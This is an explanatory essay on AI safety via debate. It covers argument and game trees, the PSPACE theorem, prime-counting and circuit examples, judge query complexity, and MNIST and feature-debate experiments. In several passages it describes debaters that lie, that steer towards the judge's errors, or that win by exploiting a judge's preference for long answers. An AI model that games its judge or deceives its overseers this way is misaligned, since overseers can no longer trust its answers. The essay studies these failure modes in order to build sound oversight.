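# Judged debate as a substitute for searching a full tree of arguments

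## Trees of arguments and how a single debate might replace them

Debate, in AI safety, is a method for training AI systems to answer questions that a human cannot check unaided. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict serves as their reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a problem with training AI on human ratings, which are of little use when the rater cannot tell good work from bad. This problem grows as the systems get better. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. A human who sees only the finished paper could easily miss this, but a second AI system rewarded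 for finding faults has a reason to point it out.

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, after which the judge picks a winner, for instance whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither gains by leaving the other's bad argument unchallenged. Normally both debaters are copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself (self-play). *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) separates the features of such a game that designers must generally accept as given from those they can choose, such as whether a debate ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the debaters stop saying anything relevant.

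Human verdicts are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict them and letting it judge most of the games. Once training is over, the system can simply state its answer. Nobody needs to hold a debate at that point, since the debates were there to supply the reward. (Researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, and only the version with a judge matters here.)

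### Two kinds of tree

The claim that an old bridge can reopen to lorries might rest on three subclaims: the beams are sound, the foundations have not shifted, and the design allows for the weight. The soundness of the beams rests on several inspections, and each inspection on a set of measurements. Together, these claims form an argument tree. Its leaves are the claims at the bottom, simple enough for a human to check directly. Its branching factor is the number of subclaims under each claim, and its depth is the number of steps from the top claim to a leaf. In the formal version that Li and colleagues use, each claim has *q* subclaims and the tree has depth *d*, so a human would have to check $q^d$ leaves to check them all. The tree also needs a rule for judging a claim from its subclaims. The rule may require every subclaim to hold, or only most of them, as when a claim counts as true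 if a majority of the published papers in a field support it.

A game tree contains every sequence of statements the two debaters could make, with the judge's verdict at the end of each. In this tree, a leaf is a finished debate, the branching factor is the number of statements open to a debater at one turn, and the depth is the number of turns. The game tree includes bad cases, bluffs and irrelevant replies as well as the one case for the bridge that the argument tree holds. Its value is the verdict that results when both sides play optimally. Optimal play means choosing, at every turn, a statement that no reply can exploit, if there is one.

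Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, drew this distinction in an interview with Daniel Filan and described how the two trees are related. One debater, Alice, has worked out an argument tree, and the other, Bob, moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. Bob disputes the claim about the beams, then one inspection of the beams, then one measurement in that inspection, and the judge examines the measurement. Each choice is a move in the game, so the debate follows one path through the game tree and one path down the argument tree. If Bob was free to go anywhere, was good at finding flaws, and still ended at a sound measurement, that is evidence that the measurements nobody examined are sound too.

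### An example with nine leaves

Suppose Alice argues that the bridge can reopen and Bob argues that it cannot. Alice opens with one of three claims, Bob gives one of three replies, and the judge decides. A verdict of 1 means Alice wins.

| Alice's claim | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Verdict after Bob's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

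Anyone with all nine verdicts can compute the tree's value from the bottom up. Bob wants a 0, so the value of each claim is the lowest verdict in its row, which is 0 for a, 1 for b, and 0 for c. Alice wants a 1, so she picks b, the claim with the highest value, and the value of the tree is max(0, 1, 0) = 1.

Two strong players can reach the same result in a single debate. Alice opens with b. Bob has no winning reply, so he makes whichever one looks best, and the judge's verdict is 1. The judge has decided one leaf instead of nine.

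The result depends on how well the players play. If Alice opens with a and Bob picks a reply at random, the claim survives two times in three even though it has a refutation. Bob's failure to find the refutation does little visible harm in this tree, because Alice's side is right anyway, though it wins for a bad reason. If the last verdict in row b were changed to 0, however, every claim would have a refutation, the value would be 0, and the bridge should stay closed. A perfect Bob would then win every time, but a random Bob would lose two debates out of three whichever claim Alice chose. Holding more debates with the same random Bob would not help, since Alice's average would approach two thirds instead of the correct value of zero.

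Board-game programmers have had a similar experience with searching paths instead of trees. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes a Go program that the physicist Brügmann wrote in 1993. Earlier programs had searched trees, but his played random moves to the end of the game many times and averaged the scores. It did not play great Go, but it played better than chance, so random paths carry some information.

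### Full search, proof and a single path

Nine leaves are no burden to anyone. The case for debate rests on how the numbers grow.

| What the judge reads | Nine-leaf tree | Branching factor 10, depth 10 | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every leaf | 9 leaves | $10^{10}$ leaves | The value |
| A smallest proof | 3 leaves | about $10^5$ leaves | The value |
| One path | 2 statements, 1 leaf | 10 statements, 1 leaf | Evidence about the value |

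At a minute per verdict, ten billion leaves would take some 19,000 years.

Proving the value of a tree takes far fewer leaves than searching all of it. In the nine-leaf tree, the three verdicts in row b are enough, because they show that Alice has a claim that survives every reply, whatever the verdicts in rows a and c. In general, a proof that Alice wins must contain one good statement for each of Alice's turns and every possible reply for each of Bob's. In a debate of ten turns with ten options at each, Bob has five turns, so the proof has $10^5$ leaves. A proof that Bob wins has the same structure with the roles exchanged.

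*Research Re* (2024), a work on searching game trees, gives the general count for a tree with branching factor *w* and depth *d* as $w^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} + w^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} - 1$, and credits the idea of such a minimal tree to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For the large tree in the table, the formula gives 199,999, about twice the figure above, because it covers games with numerical scores. A proof in those games has to show both that the score is no lower and that it is no higher, while a game with only a win and a loss as outcomes requires just one of the two.

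*Learning to Play* explains that the standard search method, alpha-beta, achieves the smaller number only if it tries the best moves first. With the moves in a bad order, it can end up searching the whole tree. Even in the nine-leaf example, a reader who begins with claim a and takes the replies in order needs six verdicts to settle the matter. So the proof, too, relies on someone who knows which statements are strong. It is also still long. At a minute each, 100,000 verdicts would fill more than 200 eight-hour working days for one question. Real debates would require far more verdicts, because a debater may say any sentence of moderate length and so has vastly more than ten options at each turn.

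The single path consists of ten statements and requires one verdict. It omits every reply that Bob could have made but did not, nine at each of his turns. The judge cannot tell whether any of those would have defeated the opposing argument. The only reason to ignore them is the belief that Bob would have used a winning reply if there was one. Barnes told Filan that a transcript in which one side wins is evidence for that side's answer only on the assumption that the opponent plays reasonably and raises the relevant criticisms. A single debate between untrained systems gives no particular reason to believe the winner. The hope is that many rounds of training on such verdicts will produce debaters for whom the assumption holds.

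A rough calculation shows how much skill this takes. If each debater finds an optimal statement 99 percent of the time, and mistakes are independent, a path of ten statements is free of mistakes about 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent per statement, the figure falls to 35 percent. Some mistakes are harmless and some cancel out, so the verdict will match the value more often than that. Assuming independence is generous, though, because two copies of the same model may well overlook the same things.

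### Three conditions

For the verdict on one path to stand in for the whole tree, three things have to hold:

1. The verdicts at the leaves are right.
2. The value of the tree is the right answer to the question.
3. Trained play is close enough to optimal play that the verdict on the path matches the value.

Changing one of the nine leaf verdicts was enough to reverse the value of the bridge example, so a judge who is right about the other eight can still get the bridge wrong. Worse, a strong debater will steer towards the one leaf where the judge errs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports something similar in preliminary experiments with a weaker model as judge. The critic soon dominated the game by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. The paper takes the view that exploiting the judge is the default outcome with current models unless designers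 restrict the players. If the leaf verdicts are wrong, better play can therefore move the final verdict further from the truth.

A debate can also reach the wrong answer when the judge is right at every leaf, because its rules can reward the wrong thing. Suppose the rules give the win to whoever finds a flaw, and Bob correctly shows that one bolt in a safe bridge is rusty. Bob wins, and the bridge stays closed. Irving and colleagues raise a related worry, that many judgements weigh several lines of evidence against each other while a debate follows only one. They propose having one debater summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

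They accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead the judge, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

### P, NP and PSPACE

Much of the theory of debate borrows its vocabulary from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A program can check a list of 300 names by looking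 up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether P and NP are the same class.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Searching a game tree is the typical example. A program that works through all $10^{10}$ leaves one after another takes a long time, but it only has to store the path it is on and the best result so far at each of the ten steps. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P. Most researchers believe that each class is strictly larger than the one inside it, though nobody has proved it.

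Irving and colleagues compare a human who answers a question directly to P, a human who checks a proposed answer to NP, and a human who judges a debate to PSPACE. The last comparison rests on a theorem that a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE question through a debate if both sides play optimally. The theorem assumes optimal play and replaces the human judge with an algorithm whose verdicts are correct by definition, so whether trained debaters play optimally and real judges decide correctly has to be established separately.

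## The 2018 proposal to judge one line of argument

The main example in the 2018 proposal is a traveller's question, "Where should I go on vacation?" In the debate Irving and colleagues describe, Alice opens with Alaska. The judge learns little from this, since somewhere else may be better. Bob answers with Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now favours Alaska again. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can think of nothing that would change the judge's mind again, she resigns and Bali wins.

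The debate ends when Alice resigns, no matter how sure the judge felt before then. The judge was sure of Bali after two statements but hadn't thought of the passport, and was sure of Alaska after three but didn't know about the expedited service.

The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches, or Hawaii, which is warm and inside the US. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) draws more of the tree and follows a second path, in which Alice objects that Bali is far too hot. Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, Bob says that it is January, and Alice loses again. A skilled Alice picks her strongest objection, so when the passport objection fails, the judge can infer that objections about the heat, the jet lag and the long flight would have failed too.

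The example shows the form of a debate better than it shows strong play. If Alice had foreseen Bob's last reply, she would not have raised the passport, and would probably have opened with Bali herself. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, perfect players need only two statements, because the second player can beat any opening except the best destination by naming a better one. With a thousand destinations, a traveller working alone would need 999 comparisons to be sure of the best, while the judge of this debate needs only one.

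### Why one refutation is enough

Suppose Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii. Bob should then win under the proposed rules. Alice had claimed that Alaska was the best answer, Bali was a sufficient reply to that claim, and naming a third place does not defend it. If she could switch, she could try a new destination at every turn, and the judge would end up reading the whole tree.

Irving and colleagues admit that the rule is unnatural for humans, who learn from each other in discussion. They defend it as a rule for the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available to them. Before then, a debater who notices its own honest mistake may do better by defending it than by correcting it. One variant they consider treats each statement as the work of a separate agent with its own reward, so the agent making Alice's seventh statement would not need to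 defend a mistake in her second. The judge would then have to decide who did better at every step, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.

A second rule also keeps debates short. A debater in the AI version needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose credit if they leave an opponent's argument unanswered. Alice's case for reopening the bridge needed all three of its subclaims, so Bob can defeat it by showing that the foundations have shifted, without discussing the beams. He can go straight to the weakest subclaim, then to the weakest support for it, and so on down a single line of argument.

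This works only because Alice needed all three subclaims, and it requires the judge to apply the rule even when it feels wrong. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge is tempted to keep believing the convincing one. They would address this by giving judges explicit instructions.

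An argument in which each step relies on the one before looks harder to shorten. In the 2018 proposal, one debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the other chooses which half to discuss. If Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, she states what she has established by step 512, and Bob says which half contains the error. After ten such choices, the judge has a single step to check.

### The central claim and the hopes that depend on it

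The whole proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings.

The 2018 proposal describes three further hopes that depend on the claim being true. The first concerns Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The hope is that at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, looking for details and counterarguments that the other missed. The second is that self-play, combined with gradient descent (adjusting a model in many small steps towards higher reward), will find approximate equilibria and stay near them. The third is that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI trained without any safety measures, because developers would otherwise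 have a reason to skip debate.

The rule about refuting one point gives some support to the central claim, because a liar has to keep every supporting statement defensible while the critic needs to refute only one. The rules don't require either debater to lie, since both may give the same answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that strong players will often tie if honesty wins, because a player who disagreed with a true statement would lose.

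But Bob gains little from needing only one flaw if the flaw is very hard to find, or if the judge can't recognise it when he points to it. A lie can be hard to tell and even harder to expose. So the argument supports debate only conditionally, and Irving and colleagues ask for experiments with human judges to find out how far that support extends.

### The PSPACE theorem

The polynomial-time judge in the theorem is an algorithm *H*, which outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Adding statements to the debate produces a ladder of problem classes, which Irving and colleagues match with ways of training AI:

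| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)=1$ | P | Supervised learning (copying correct examples) |
| 1 | $\exists x: H(q,x)=1$ | NP | Reinforcement learning (seeking reward) |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y: H(q,x,y)=1$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | Two-round games |
| *n*, fixed | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots : H(q,x_0,\ldots)=1$ | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ | *n*-round games |
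| Polynomially many | The same, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

Each ∃ is a move by Alice, who needs only one statement that works. Each ∀ is a move by Bob, because Alice's statement has to work against all of his replies. The nine-leaf bridge example belongs in the third row because there is a claim, b, for which every reply leads to a verdict of 1.

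The proof starts from the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written in the form of the bottom row, with a suitable *H* and a number of statements that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. In a debate judged by *H*, Alice and Bob take turns choosing the statements in this formula. If the formula is true, Alice always has a statement that keeps it true whatever Bob says next, so she wins with optimal play. If it is false, Bob can keep it false and win.

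The idea behind the textbook result is the halving trick again. A program with a small memory can still run for an enormous number of steps, say $2^{100}$. Alice claims that the program ends in "yes", and she states what its memory contains halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then gives the memory at the middle of that half, and after 100 rounds the two are arguing about one step, which *H* can check. Each midpoint is an ∃ and each choice of a half is a ∀. Every statement is short because the memory is small. (The program must be deterministic. Simulations with random steps need a different method.)

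The theorem is much older than the idea of using it for AI safety. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits it to work by Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer in 1976 and by the two of them with Dexter Kozen in 1981. Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall had essentially shown in 1976 what debates with a fixed number of rounds can decide. Irving and colleagues later suggested that the weak judge could be a person and the two powerful players could be trained AI systems.

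### Counting primes up to 16 and up to 2<sup>40</sup>

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. Up to 16 there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half's count is wrong. They repeat this with the half Bob chose until one number is left.

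| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have split her counts differently, but Bob would still have been able to expose the error. Two correct counts add up to a correct total, so if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob can keep choosing a wrong half until he reaches a single number. If Alice had said six and given true counts throughout, every path would have ended at a number she described correctly. Her best strategy is therefore to start with the true count. The judge does four additions to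 check that the halves sum to the whole, and tests one number instead of sixteen.

Debate saves the judge much more work as the range grows. The range up to $2^{40}$ contains about 1.1 trillion numbers, of which 41,203,088,796 are prime, according to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of primes <= 2^n*. Checking every number for one minute would take a judge about two million years. In the debate, halving the range forty times leaves one number, so the judge does forty additions and one test.

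Bob's work doesn't shrink in the same way, because he has to know the true count in at least one of the halves at every stage to tell which half is wrong. If he guesses, he catches a single false prime one time in 16 in the small example and about one time in a trillion in the large one. If he identifies the wrong half 99 percent of the time at each stage, and his mistakes are independent, he catches it in about 67 percent of debates in the large example.

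Irving and colleagues note that the best known method for counting primes up to $2^n$ takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. For $n=40$ that is about a million steps, which is easy for a computer. For $n=200$ it is about $10^{30}$, which is infeasible, although the judge would still need only 200 additions and one test. A judge could therefore settle some questions with little work if anyone were able to play the debate.

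### How little the judge has to read

In the prime debate, the judge hears every statement. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate a judge needs to look at. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays optimally. It counts bits of both the question and the transcript, and puts no limit on how much the debaters write.

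The simplest result concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. If a circuit with *s* gates can answer the question, the judge needs to inspect at most $\log_2(s)+3$ bits. For a circuit with $2^{20}$ gates (about a million), the limit is 23 bits.

In the proof, Alice argues that the circuit's output is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits needed to identify one gate among $2^{20}$, Alice's value for that gate, and the gate's two inputs, then checks whether the value follows from the inputs. Bob wins if it doesn't. He also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice has written a 1 there, because she has conceded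 that the output is 1.

A three-gate circuit shows why a false output always leaves Bob a wrong gate to point to. Suppose the input bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first gate takes the AND of the first two bits, the second takes the OR of the last two, and the third takes the AND of those results. All three gates should output 1, but Alice wants to claim that the final output is 0. If she writes the gate outputs as 1, 1, 0, Bob points to the third gate, since 1 AND 1 is not 0. If she writes 1, 0, 0, the third gate is consistent, but the second is wrong, since 0 OR 1 is not 0. She can move the error to another gate but can't remove it, because if every gate is right, the output is right too.

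Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination. The term here means pointing to one faulty step in a written computation. (In other work on debate it means questioning earlier copies of a debater.)

Cross-examination in this sense can also be applied to the judge's work. After any debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a faulty step. A new judge then checks only that step. If the original judge's work fits in a circuit of *m* gates, the new judge inspects at most $\log_2(m)+3$ bits. Since *m* is polynomial in the length *n* of the question, this number is $O(\log n)$, meaning it grows no faster than a constant times $\log n$.

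A judge who inspects $O(\log n)$ bits can decide exactly the yes-or-no questions in PSPACE/poly. In this class, which is slightly larger than PSPACE, the algorithm also receives a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is fair if the judge's circuit is about as large as the question. If the circuit has $n^3$ gates for a question of $n$ bits, the bound is about $3 \times 20 + 3 = 63$. This is still small, but the constant factor depends on how complex the judging is.

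They also show that the judge can't do much better. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions. So if every bit of a million-bit question might matter, the judge must read about 20 bits. A judge who flips coins and accepts a one-in-three chance of error can read at most about three fewer.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) had already shown that a judge who flips $O(\log n)$ coins can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, regardless of its length. That count excludes the bits of the question, and the judge has some chance of accepting a false answer. The debaters must also write in a code designed so that a few random checks are likely to expose cheating. The 2026 protocol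 uses more bits but has no chance of error when the debaters play optimally, and its check is much easier to explain to a person.

The main limitation for human oversight is that the proof requires the decision to be written as a circuit known to both debaters. Nobody can write such a circuit for deciding whether a research plan is reckless, because that takes judgement, unlike checking whether 1 AND 1 makes 0. Alice also has to write a million values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include debaters with limited computation, judges that are themselves opaque models, and questions about human values. They also leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

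### Judges who make mistakes

Irving and colleagues say that their complexity arguments are "analogies only" and that they don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, in principle, debate could be limited only by the strength of the models and their training, and not by the judge's weakness. They say a better theory should replace assumptions such as a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computation.

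A single mistake by the judge can decide the prime debate. Alice chooses how to divide her count at each halving, so she can assign the extra prime to any composite number. If the judge mistakenly believes that 15 is prime, she can assign it there, and her false count of seven wins whatever Bob does. Even in the range up to $2^{40}$, one such mistake is enough, provided that Alice knows which number the judge gets wrong. An error that rare would hardly ever matter if the judge checked numbers at random.

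Human judges will also face statements they only half understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference whose premises they both accept. A judge who doesn't know what a "forgetful functor" is can still check whether a conclusion about them follows from three stated premises. If Alice loses, she can't move on to another lemma, because she claimed that this one was the *first* mistake.

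The 2018 paper acknowledges that judging a single line of argument will probably leave readers uneasy, because a debater might be able to slip in a statement that only appears logical. A judge might also follow any three consecutive statements in a debate of a hundred without grasping the whole. In theory that is enough, since the PSPACE result still holds for judges who see only a small window at a time, but real people restricted in this way may make more mistakes.

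*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides some evidence on whether debate improves verdicts. It took account of what judges believed before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from knowledge they already had. The humans corrected their judgements, but the weaker models did not. This is encouraging for the use of human judges but raises doubts about the plan to let a trained model judge most debates, although a model trained specifically to predict human verdicts might do better.

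### Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence

Prime counting suits debate unusually well because the total is the sum of the counts for smaller ranges. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, and the same holds when that half is split again.

Even for a question as simple as the average of a large set of measurements, the debaters have to halve the set repeatedly until one measurement is left, so the debate needs at least as many steps as there are halvings. They also have to compute each subset's average and describe the subset in a way the judge can follow.

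A case built from many pieces of weak evidence is harder to judge by one line of argument, because the conclusion can hold even if one piece is wrong. A historian may believe a letter is genuine because of its paper, ink, spelling and signature, while accepting that any one of them could mislead. If Bob refutes the evidence from spelling and the judge rejects the whole case, Bob wins unfairly. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that Bob may attack a weak point only if Alice overstated her confidence in it.

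This remedy creates another problem, because even an honest Alice will probably overstate some of her confidence levels. Suppose she gives twenty, each as likely to be a little too high as a little too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that none is too high is about one in a million. Bob can look for the worst one and attack it. The judge therefore has to forgive small overstatements, which lets a dishonest Alice slightly overstate all twenty. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are necessary before anyone can be confident in debates of this kind, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

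### Imperfect play and training that goes in circles

A Nash equilibrium doesn't by itself guarantee that near-optimal debaters will be honest, because it only describes play in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues think that adding randomness to the theoretical models would let researchers define and study approximate play. They also expect a lot to depend on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much credit a debater gets for a better argument compared with pointing out a flaw.

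A debate with only a winner and a loser encourages gambling, because a debater who expects to lose risks nothing by trying it. The gamble might be a subtle argument with a small chance of proving important, which is useful, or a lie with a small chance of going unnoticed. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the opposite score, so that neither benefits from a gamble that lowers their average score. This requires finer judgements from the human. They also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of the judge.

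Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies. Once neither lies, they get no practice at catching lies and forget how. One of them then starts lying again and wins until the other relearns the skill.

A common remedy is to keep old versions of the debaters as opponents, so that the current version still faces some that lie. Irving and colleagues note that this sometimes works but isn't guaranteed to, and that it isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against a pool of earlier opponents, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play should settle at optimal play, and they say in OpenAI's announcement of the method that debate isn't guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

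Researchers can detect some of these failures by asking for the judge's opinion throughout the debate. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, the method isn't working. A settled opinion alone is only weak evidence that the method works, because the judge's opinion will also settle if both debaters have overlooked the same objection.

### Questions too deep to settle

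Some questions will need more statements than a debate allows. A debater forced to answer yes or no would then have to bluff, and the judge couldn't tell the bluff from knowledge. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance. The debater must successfully argue that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise debaters could win every debate by saying that nobody knows.

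In the vacation example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different for anyone to rank them with confidence. When Bob names an advantage of Bali, she can try to answer with an advantage of Alaska that the traveller considers incomparable to it. To defeat her argument, Bob has to find an advantage she can't answer this way.

The idea is more precise for a game. Suppose the question is who wins from a given position, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long to settle. The two play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her loss. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was not too deep. If he can't, Alice has justified her claim of ignorance.

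Alice must show that the tree's long branches affect the answer, not only that they exist. Irving and colleagues give two small trees in which one player wants a low final number, the other wants a high one, and the debate allows only two of the three moves. The question is whether the value is at most 4. In one tree, the player who wants a low number can head for a branch that ends within the limit at a 4 or a 2, so the longer branches are irrelevant. In the other tree, that player can avoid the long branch only by accepting a 10. The answer therefore depends on what lies beyond the limit, and the opponent can prove this by playing towards the long branch and stopping there.

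It is difficult to set the right standard for accepting a plea of ignorance. If judges are too easily persuaded that nothing is certain, the debaters will always plead ignorance and the method will be useless, but everyone will notice. If judges are too reluctant to accept ignorance, Alice may give a confident answer to a question that is too deep for the debate, and Bob may be unable to win by saying so. This failure is harder to notice because the transcript looks the same as one in which Alice was right.

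## Testing short debates on digits, hidden features and Go

Experimenters can test whether debates reach the right answer by holding them on questions whose answers they already know. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 with images of handwritten digits.

### Six pixels of a digit

The images come from MNIST, a standard machine-learning dataset. Both debaters have the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, gets only the pixels they reveal. They reveal one pixel per turn, for a total of four or six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they choose which ones to reveal from the nonzero pixels, where the pen touched.

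Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to name a digit from randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and then kept it fixed, because training it together with the debaters would have required the true answers, which debate is supposed to do without. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. In the main version, the liar named a false digit before either player revealed a pixel, and the judge then compared only the two claimed digits. In the other version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge's first choice among all ten was wrong.

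| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's wins, no commitment | Honest player's wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns of percentages, because in both the judge chooses among ten digits. Debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. With commitment, the judge has an easier task. Whenever it ranks the truth first among ten digits, it also ranks the truth above any single lie, so it would score above 59.4 percent on random pixels too. But Irving and colleagues also played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. To keep lucky searches from inflating the liar's score, they averaged three runs per lie. Without averaging, the honest player's results were slightly lower, at 83.8 and 87.7 percent.

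Commitment helps the honest player because the liar must defend the same lie against every reply. Suppose the digit is a 4 and the honest player has two possible last pixels. After one, the judge ranks 9 first, then 4, then 7. After the other, it ranks 7 first, then 4, then 9. An uncommitted liar wins either way because 4 never ranks first. If the liar has committed to 9 or 7, the honest player can win by choosing the pixel that makes the judge rank 4 above that digit. Commitment leaves the number of pixel sequences unchanged, but far fewer of them end in a win for the liar.

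The tree is still large. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, of which about 150 are typically nonzero. There are about $10^{13}$ ordered sequences of six nonzero pixels. Order doesn't affect the judge, so only about 14 billion sets matter. The players chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and samples the promising ones more often. They tried 10,000 continuations (rollouts) per move, or 60,000 per six-pixel game, which covers at most one set in 240,000. With four pixels, there are about 20 million sets and 40,000 rollouts, or at most one set in 500. The search was weakest at the start. By the last move, only about 145 pixels remained, and 10,000 rollouts were more than enough to try them all.

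The final verdict rests on one path, but each rollout also needed a verdict from the judge. Running each of nine lies three times took 27 games per image, or about 1.6 million verdicts in the six-pixel version for each order of play, which is feasible for a classifier but not for a person. The players also searched each test image with full access to the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how trained debaters would perform on new questions.

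The lies that succeeded were mostly about 8s and 9s. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rule didn't allow it.

### When a few features settle the question

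Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey turned the pixel game into a mathematical model, called feature debate, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. It works as follows:

1. A world *w* is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The judge knows how likely each world is in advance.
2. The question asks for the value of some function $f(w)$, also between 0 and 1.
3. The debaters know the world. They state answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds, with a random choice of who starts.
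4. The judge's final belief $\hat f$ is the average value of *f* over the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probability.
5. The first debater scores $|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$ and the second scores the opposite, so the answer closer to the judge's belief wins.

This judge updates perfectly but ignores that the debaters picked the evidence. The digit judge had a similar weakness because it had trained on random pixels.

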